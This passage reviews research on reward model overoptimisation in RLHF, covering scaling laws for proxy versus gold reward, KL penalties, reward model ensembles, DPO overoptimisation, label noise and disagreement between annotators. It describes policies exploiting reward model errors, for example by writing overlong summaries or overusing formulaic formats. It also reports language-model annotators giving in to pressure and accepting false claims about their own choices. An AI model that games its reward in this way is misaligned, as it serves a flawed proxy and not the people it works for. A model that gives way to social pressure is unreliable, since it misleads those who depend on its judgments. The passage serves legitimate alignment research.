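For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-N reaches its highest gold reward, 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain would disappear entirely at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. An experiment with best-of-N can therefore show only the beginning of the decline in gold reward.

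Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. The curve for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried either predicted worse or needed another constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward, which is the score a developer without a gold model would see.

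Gao and colleagues explain the two constants by different kinds of error. Errors that are independent of the gold reward and have light tails slow the rise without reversing it, as the argument about error tails showed, so they affect a. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the training data, such as answers much longer than the ones that taught the reward model to favour length.

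### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. In best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly with size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the constant a fitted all sizes, and only b fell as the models grew. By the formulas above, a smaller b means that true reward peaks after more optimisation and at a higher value.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A model that gives both answers a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons reached 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different ones reached 0.655, so the models needed new data, not just more training. Larger models needed almost as many comparisons to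 cross the threshold. Gao and colleagues note that some of OpenAI's other findings contradict this, so it may be specific to their setup.

Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked for both at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold reward. The experiment compared only these two sizes.

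With reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose and began to fall at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-N. Best-of-N only picks among answers that the reference policy already gives, while reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step. Without a penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of the changes may have nothing to do with reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in different methods.

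Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to that point, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The penalty could keep a policy from going past the peak, but it didn't raise the peak.

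At the same divergence, the runs with a penalty had a higher learned reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward. This can happen because the penalised objective favours the highest learned reward at each divergence, including any part of it that is error. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the training algorithm's settings), which they mostly left at their defaults. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in each update, which slows its movement away from the starting point. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

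The fitted curve suggests another remedy, which is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Suppose training has k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and the constants stay the same. Adding up the gains gives:

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

With b = 0.2, splitting a distance of 5 into four rounds would add 1.39 to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues derived the formula behind this figure but didn't test it. They expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

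### Label noise and ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the learned reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They labelled one pair of answers for each of 46,000 prompts, and in some runs they added noise by reversing 25% of the labels, to imitate disagreement between annotators.

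Noise made the fall in gold reward easier to see. Coste and colleagues could run best-of-N only up to N = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and found overoptimisation hard to observe in that range with error-free labels. When 25% of labels were reversed, the average gold reward from single reward models rose and then fell within that range. With unlimited data, random flips would mostly shrink the learned reward gaps, so the earlier fall probably comes from limited data. The reward models also trained for five passes over the data, which gave them time to memorise wrong labels.

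An individual reward model's loss on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to whether it would be overoptimised. Among five models trained on the same error-free labels, the one with the highest loss wasn't overoptimised, but some with lower losses were.

Coste and colleagues tried to reduce overoptimisation with ensembles of five reward models. The models had the same training data but different random starting values in their output layers, and saw the data in different orders. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose one answer gets scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another gets 1.5 from every model:

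| Combined score | Scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | Scores 1.5 from all five |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0 | 1.5 |

The mean favours the answer that a single model overrates, while the other two rules favour the answer on which the models agree. Like pessimism about poorly covered options, those two rules penalise uncertainty, here measured by how much the models disagree.

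In best-of-N, both cautious rules avoided overoptimisation, with or without label noise. Taking the mean avoided it with error-free labels but not with 25% noise. With a 44-million-parameter reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% without noise and 75% with it. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward's zero point is arbitrary, and moving it would change them. The ensembles' answers beat those chosen by single models about 58% of the time in the noisy setting, a more modest gain. With the largest reward model, they won more than 72% of the time.

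In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced overoptimisation when there was no KL penalty. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A policy trained on a single reward model with noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2 and ended with a much lower gold reward. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty alone doesn't raise the peak. The ensembles kept their advantage when Coste and colleagues reversed 35% of the labels, and when they extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with 25% reversed.

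Disagreement between the five models helps to explain these results. It was much higher from the start with 25% noise. The variance of the scores rose by a factor of about 2.5 during training when the policy optimised the mean, compared with only about 20% when it optimised the score with the variance penalty. The policy that optimised the mean was therefore moving towards answers on which the models disagreed.

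An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in reward models trained mostly on human preferences. They pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time.

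Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. Both kinds beat single models, but neither eliminated overoptimisation. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, because all the reward models in the ensemble gave these outputs higher scores. The study had no hidden reward to measure against, so it judged answers with a larger reward model trained on the same data and with a separate language model, PaLM 2.

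Each reward model in an ensemble may learn a different additive constant for a prompt, which would make the lowest or median score meaningless. To prevent this, the training loss included a small penalty that kept the sum of the two rewards in each pair near zero.

### The same pattern without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is prone to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, using DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, whose loss is zero once the winner's implicit reward leads by at least 1. They ran each method with seven values of β. Instead of a gold reward, they measured quality by win rate, the share of 256 prompts on which GPT-4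 preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset.

As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference, the win rate first rose and then fell. At small values of β, the win rate often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest models' win rates began to fall almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO and SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. But IPO also stays closer to the reference policy at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from optimising less.

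The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also matched these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The results therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which formula is right.

The fall is also harder to interpret here, because people labelled the comparisons but GPT-4 judged the summaries. A policy that learned a preference the annotators had but GPT-4 lacks would win less often too.

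Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this happens because the data determine little about the policy. The DPO loss depends only on the answers that appear in the comparisons. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain one label for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely. For any value of β, a policy that gives A and B a probability of 0.49 each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.01 each and C the remaining 0.98, although the second is much further from the reference.

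One experiment tested whether training moves probability to unseen answers in practice. It trained a small recurrent network on short sequences of three possible actions, with only one labelled comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs gave very different results, as we would expect if many policies fit equally well.

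In the summarisation experiments, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons also barely predicted the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO that disappeared when they compared models of the same size. Correcting for answer length, which DPO tends to exploit, changed the curve but didn't stop the win rate from falling.

### How much reward the comparisons can support

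Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. For M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in hidden reward grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

The derivation uses a simple model. Each possible answer has a hidden reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p, so comparisons collected for one prompt are more useful for others when p is larger. The reference policy picks a suitable answer without using any information about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons, and its gain is the amount by which its reward exceeds μ.

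The square root of a logarithm appears because the highest of m independent normal draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those. A limit of K nats has a similar effect, because the policy can then be no more selective than about one answer in e^K. The tighter of these two limits determines the gain.

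The proof treats the two limits separately. For the divergence, let R be the hidden reward of the chosen answer. A standard inequality relates the averages of a quantity under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. Applied to t(R − μ), for any positive t, it gives:

t × gain ≤ K + log E_ref[e^(t(R − μ))]

The average on the right is over the reference policy. Since that policy ignores the rewards, R is normal under it and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For example, picking the best of 1,000 answers with a perfect learned reward gains 3.24σ on average, just below the bound of 3.44σ at K = 5.9 nats.

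For the data, the proof uses the fact that an answer in no comparison still has an expected reward of μ, so choosing it adds nothing to the gain. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of R − μ among the suitable answers that appear in comparisons, or zero if none is positive. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so:

e^(t E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2)

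Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the bound log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, whose minimum over t is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The argument holds for both error-free and Bradley–Terry labels, because noise can't add information about answers that nobody compared.

Extra data therefore raises the data bound very slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the bound is 2.27 for 600 comparisons and 4.17 for 300,000. Doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 4%.

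Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. The policy takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once. This ranks all the answers if the labels are noiseless; if they are noisy, the policy scores each answer by its share of wins. As M and K grow, its gain comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Bradley–Terry noise delays this but doesn't change the gain's rate of growth.

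The result suggests letting K, the limit on how far the policy moves, grow like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, the policy could move 2.3 nats further, which in best-of-N means drawing about ten times as many answers. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the limit would be about 8 nats, or roughly the best of 8,000 answers.

This theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why it falls. It defines the learned reward as each answer's expected hidden reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the average hidden reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured requires a learned reward that overrates some answers, as a trained network can.

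### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law in the experiment described earlier, with its 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and three sizes of learned reward model. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. For every trained reward model, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold reward on new prompts. They then fitted the peak gain from ten values of M with a constant plus a multiple of √log M, and compared this with three other functions. In the noisy runs, Bradley–Terry sampling changed 33.6% of the labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each function explains, for best-of-N:

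| Learned reward model | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Error-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With error-free labels, the fit to √log M had an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Reweighting the sampled answers towards those with high learned rewards, instead of taking the one with the highest, gave similar results.

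The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fits about as well as √log M, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger models with error-free labels, √log M fits significantly better. The two are hard to distinguish because √log M plotted against log M is almost a straight line between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The curve rises by 1.02 and is never much more than 0.04 above the line joining its ends.

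The experiment also differs from the theory in several ways. In the theory, a comparison provides information only about the answers it contains, but the experiment scored new answers to new prompts, so the reward models had to generalise. Because the researchers increased M by adding prompts, the gains may come partly from a greater variety of prompts and not just from more comparisons. The gold rewards weren't exactly normal either, as very low scores were more common than very high ones in the four prompts the researchers examined. The good fit despite these differences suggests that the law may hold beyond the conditions its proof assumes, but it doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism.

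The experiment trained no policy and used no human labels. It also used the gold reward to choose the best N, which a developer with only human comparisons can't do. The law predicts how the best achievable gain grows with data, but a developer would still need another way to find that N.

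## Whether simulated noise resembles human disagreement

Most of the simulations so far assume that all annotators share one reward that stays the same throughout labelling, that their errors are independent of each other, and that the chance of an error depends on the answers' content only through the margin. Reward training for real language models usually makes similar assumptions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this training treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a single truth.

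Even one person's ratings often don't fit a single fixed reward. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In the PRISM dataset, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the share was about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable because the prompts weren't identical, but a simulated annotator with one fixed reward would rarely score similar prompts this differently.

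The other two premises imply that people disagree mostly about near-ties, apart from a few careless clicks. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) left out examples where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, and still found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of all examples in HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists causes that earlier research has found for such disagreement, including ambiguous wording, different interpretations and different values. People who share an interpretation or a value will depart from the majority in the same direction on the same kinds of answer, so their "errors" are correlated and depend on content.

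### Secretly swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold their preferences between answers. The study used choice blindness, a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose for the alternative, then asks the person to explain the choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between an AI assistant's replies. On half of the trials, a second page showed the chosen answer alone and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, this page instead showed the rejected answer and described it as the person's choice.

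Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. In 21% of the swaps, the person's written explanation described the substituted answer as if they had chosen it. In 34.5%, it described the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests some memory of that choice. In another 35.5%, it was too vague to match to either answer.

The swap came after the choice, so failing to notice it doesn't mean the original label was wrong. Participants also saw only one answer when they wrote their explanations, while annotation platforms often display both throughout. Having people repeat the same comparison later would test stability directly, but Wu leaves that to future work. Disagreement with other people is more direct evidence of unreliable labels. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance.

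Language models that replace human annotators have similar weaknesses. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. Under explicit pressure to reconsider a correctly reported choice, 13 models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Labels from such models can therefore depend on the wording of the conversation, which a fixed flip rate doesn't capture.

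### Reversing labels in a real dataset

Wu also measured how reversed labels affect reward models trained on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. One model had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion. The experiment reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random and left the 8,552 test comparisons unaltered. For the smaller model, the results were:

| Labels reversed | Fall in pair accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the uncorrupted model |
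|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Accuracy falls less than one might expect from the last column because the uncorrupted model already gets many test pairs wrong, so some of the changed rankings are corrections. The average learned margin between the preferred and rejected answers shrinks much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates that it halves when 16.3% of labels are reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

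The earlier calculations predict most of this pattern, since uniform flips shrink gaps but preserve their order. With unlimited labels, a flip rate of 25% halves a very small gap, and lower rates halve larger gaps (about 16% for a gap of 2.7). The larger model's 32.6% is higher than this theory predicts for any gap, so it probably depends on details of training or of the estimate. That figure comes from a curve fitted to the five measurements and lies between two tested rates, 30% and 50%.

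Reversing 30% of the labels did much more damage when Wu reversed the pairs with the smallest margins than when he reversed those with the largest. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the uncorrupted model in the first case and 23% in the second. Reversing the smallest-margin pairs also nearly eliminated the average margin in both models, while reversing the largest-margin pairs left it largely intact. If people are least reliable on pairs with small margins, flipping labels uniformly at random may understate the harm from their errors.

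But this test is harsher than ordinary uncertainty, because annotators who guessed on the closest 30% of pairs would get only half of them wrong, or 15% of all labels. The result is also surprising, because a wrong label on an obvious pair affects the fit more than one on a close pair. In Bukharin and colleagues' robot experiments, reversing the pairs with the largest gaps was very harmful. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs, but doesn't test this explanation.

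The last experiment used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Selecting with the uncorrupted model raised the average gold reward by 0.335, while selecting with a model trained on 50% reversed labels raised it by almost nothing. However, the gold reward was the uncorrupted model's own score, including any mistakes that model had learned from the original labels. The experiment therefore measures how far reversed labels move a reward model away from the uncorrupted one, not how much worse people would find the chosen answers.

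Every corrupted model's own scores rose with N, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. This would happen with any reward, because adding more answers can't lower the highest score.

### One reward for people who want different things

People can disagree even when nobody makes a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or the day of the week.

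One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students about college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or leave it out. Suppose that 80% of the students have high incomes and slightly prefer the answer without the grant, while the other 20% benefit greatly from hearing about it:

| Answer | Reward for the 80% | Reward for the 20% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
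| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

If each student's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, the answer without the grant wins 73.1% of comparisons by high-income students and almost none by low-income students. It wins 58.5% of all comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.34 higher. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the trained policy leaves out the grant 97% of the time. This lowers the average reward from 1.4 under the reference policy to 0.84.

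More labels would only confirm the 58.5% figure. Raising the grant's value to low-income students from 10 to 1,000 would hardly change the labels, because those students already choose it almost every time.

With more than two answers, the fit ranks them by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random answer from the data. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for a learner with unlimited labels that can assign any reward to each answer. Define f(t) as the average predicted win rate of an answer with reward t:

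f(t) = average of σ(t − r̂(b)) over the answers b in the data

As with flipped labels, the fit matches each answer's average predicted win rate to its observed win rate, so f(r̂(a)) is the Borda count of a. Since f is increasing, an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher learned reward. Zermelo found this matching of win rates before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

The Borda order is correct when there is a single hidden reward, but it can differ from the order of the average rewards when there are several. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual distributions, the two orders agree if each person's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The noise in a standard simulation resembles such deviations. The grant example violates the condition because the large difference between people is about one particular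 answer.

They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average rewards from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. If people in the grant example make no errors, low-income students always choose the grant and everyone else always rejects it, whether it is worth 10 or 2 to low-income students. The labels are the same in both cases, but the grant's average reward is above the other answer's 0.8 if it is worth 10 to those students (an average of 2) and below it if it is worth 2 (an average of 0.4).

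The average may not be the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and an average gives them the most influence. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend the average reward across types of user as the natural choice for a single policy, since other weightings count people unequally. They also show that DPO's implicit reward follows the Borda order, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

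The Borda count has two further weaknesses in their examples. The first is that it can favour an answer that nobody strongly wants. Suppose all users give a medium-length summary a reward of 1. One third give a long summary 4 and a short one 0, another third give the short one 4 and the long one 0, and the rest give both 0. The long and short summaries have the highest average reward, 1.33 each, but the medium one has the highest Borda count. It wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others under Bradley–Terry labels, but would win two thirds of them with error-free labels.

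As with the cyclic preferences earlier, the ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the data. Consider two equally common types of user and three answers:

| Answer | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, the second answer ranks first. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the first answer ranks first instead, though no preference has changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that, for similar reasons, adding paraphrases of one answer to the data can change how other answers rank.

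### Methods that allow for disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. One version learns a mean and a spread, and calculates win probabilities with the formula that Fang and colleagues later combined with anchors. Another learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced reward levels. A wide range is meant to indicate hidden context, so more data won't necessarily narrow it.

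The test used options numbered from 0 to 1 and a hidden coin toss. If an option's number, a, is below 0.8, its reward is always a. From 0.8 upwards, the reward is either 2a or 0, depending on the coin. Every option's average reward is therefore a, so option 1 is the best on average. But an option just below 0.8 beats a random alternative about 90% of the time, while option 1 does so only 55% of the time. The ordinary fit closely followed these win rates, known as Borda counts, instead of the average rewards. The distributional fits gave wide ranges to the options above 0.8, whose rewards depend on the coin.

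The test shows that the method can detect hidden context, which is different from recovering the average ranking. The model also treats the values of the two options in a comparison as independent, although the same coin toss affects both.

HH-RLHF provides a less artificial test because annotators judged some of its pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in reward that the answers explain, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the model version that predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's reward, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The model's input did not include which instruction applied to each pair.

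They also scored each answer by a very low quantile of its estimated range, which penalises answers that one objective favours and the other opposes. On prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the version with reward levels when it used the low quantile. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

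Another method keeps a single reward but changes the loss. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the ordinary fit gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. If rewards are linear and the feature differences are normally distributed, the learned weights point in the same direction as an average of individual weights, where each person counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p) and p is their probability of choosing the first option in a pair. Someone who chooses with 99% certainty on every pair would count about a twenty-fifth as much as someone who is nearly indifferent.

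Their sign estimator looks for the reward that picks the recorded winner most often, regardless of the margin. This count has no useful slope for training, so they use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training. The method recovers the order of the average rewards if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, because the majority in each pair then prefers the answer with the higher average. For linear rewards, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labels, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many labels, compared with 100 times for an ordinary fit to a correct model.

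Symmetry is a strong condition, and the college example doesn't meet it. The sign estimator would also leave out the grant in that example, because the answer without the grant wins most comparisons.

The experiment simulated people with 200 "digital twins", language-model personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a linear reward to each persona, drew new labels from these rewards, and treated their average as the truth. With 200,000 labels, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned and true weights from 63° to 41°. The share of pairs that the learned reward ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% or 13% to about 8%. The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry condition exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it.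 But one language model produced all their preferences, and real people may differ in ways that it doesn't reproduce.

Recording who gave each label can help further. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from the same annotator are enough for an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user labels every pair, a different loss finds the best policy for the average reward, given unlimited data. However, it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree, and they prove that no loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still be correct. Using all the data would require fitting separate reward models for different users, which takes more resources.

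### Estimates of noise in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in five public datasets at 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer, 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. However, 39% may not be a realistic flip rate for simulations of HH-RLHF.

The figures come from Cleanlab, which automatically flags labels that look wrong given a model's predictions. It does not identify the reason a label looks wrong. An annotator may have clicked the wrong button, the two answers may be almost equally good, or the annotator may belong to a minority with different values. The model's prediction may also be wrong.

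The HH-RLHF figure may refer to individual answers rather than comparisons. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu reports, so the tool probably judged each answer separately. If so, a good answer that lost to a slightly better one could look like an error even though the comparison was labelled correctly.

Agreement rates between people don't determine the error rate either. Wu cites agreement of about 63% between the dataset's annotators and its researchers, and infers that 10–15% of the labels are noise. But if both groups erred independently at those rates, they would agree about 75% to 82% of the time. Agreement of 63% would require error rates of about 25% in both groups, or 37% among the annotators if the researchers never erred. These calculations assume that each pair has one right answer. If people want different things, some of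 the disagreement isn't error, and a corrected loss that used the full disagreement rate as its flip rate would inflate the learned reward gaps.

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues chose the three datasets with few flagged labels, treated the datasets' labels as correct, and flipped some of them. They argue that errors in real preference data depend on the content, but they describe the noise they added with only two rates, one for positive labels and one for negative ones. Good results in this test are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the flagged labels in HH-RLHF.

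### The case for simple flips

Random flips are still useful because they isolate one cause. If an experimenter reverses 20% of the labels and changes nothing else, any consistent difference in the result comes from the flips. Two human datasets with different levels of agreement usually also differ in their prompts, annotators and instructions, so a difference in performance could have many causes.

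Flips are also exactly repeatable. Other researchers can reverse the same labels, test several methods on identical data and repeat the experiment with hundreds of random draws. Simple theory predicts many of the results, such as how many extra labels each flip rate requires, so a large departure from the prediction can reveal a bug or an overlooked effect of training. Flips leave the hidden reward unchanged, so it is clear what the learner should recover. When annotators have different rewards, the experimenter must first decide whether the goal is the average, the majority's choice or something else.

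An experimenter can add real disagreement and keep most of these advantages by giving groups of simulated annotators different hidden rewards. In the grant example, the experimenter could vary the share of low-income students from 0% to 50%. Mentioning the grant has the higher average reward once low-income students make up more than 9% of the group, but it gets most of the labels only above 32%. Between those two shares, the learned reward ranks the wrong answer first, however many labels the experimenter collects.

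## Which results carry over to language models

Small experiments can inform work on language models in three ways. The same mechanism might occur in both, as when flipped labels shrink the learned reward gaps. Methods might rank in the same order, so that a loss that does well on 100 options also does well on text. Specific numbers might also carry over, such as the best penalty strength β or the share of wrong labels above which training fails. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. AuxDPO, for example, beat DPO both in its three-option example and on language models, but perhaps for different reasons.

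Researchers often justify their gold reward model by its size. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) simulates human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models it trains. The argument is that a large simulator resembles a person better than a small one does, because human choices may also be too complex for the learner to represent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar case for having a small reward model imitate a large one. This is a good reason to expect results to carry over, but testing whether they do requires human labels.

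### Mechanisms

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran the same training with simulated and human labels. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 demonstrations, then collected comparisons of its answers to another 10,000 instructions. For the simulated labels, they wrote 13 prompts that asked OpenAI's models to pick the better answer. Five prompts went to GPT-4, four to ChatGPT and four to an older model, Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two of them asked for longer or shorter answers. They also flipped 25% of the simulated labels used for training, to imitate the inconsistency of individual people.

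They measured variability by how often a label disagreed with the majority of three other labels from the same source, and then optimised a reward model trained on each source:

| Source of labels | Disagreement with the majority | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators with 25% flips | 43% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators without flips | 26% | No |
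| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |

The win rate is the share of answers preferred to Davinci003's. The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% against 66%), but training on its labels looked quite different from training on human labels. With the prompt's labels, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which the human results contradict. When the researchers flipped some of this prompt's labels, overoptimisation seemed to appear there too, so label noise was its main cause in the simulator.

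Dubois and colleagues chose the flip rate to produce the match with human data, so the match is less impressive than it looks. They tried 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and kept the lowest rate that led to overoptimisation. They could remove variability from the simulator but not from people, so they only hypothesise that it causes part of the fall with human labels. Still, the runs with human labels used people as both annotators and judges, which is rare. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation relied on synthetic settings, and its own more realistic test used GPT-4o instead of human judges.

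Label noise also shrinks reward gaps in language models. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As they flipped more labels, the predicted win probabilities moved towards one-half for every dataset and model size. Wu's later experiment on HH-RLHF showed the same pattern.

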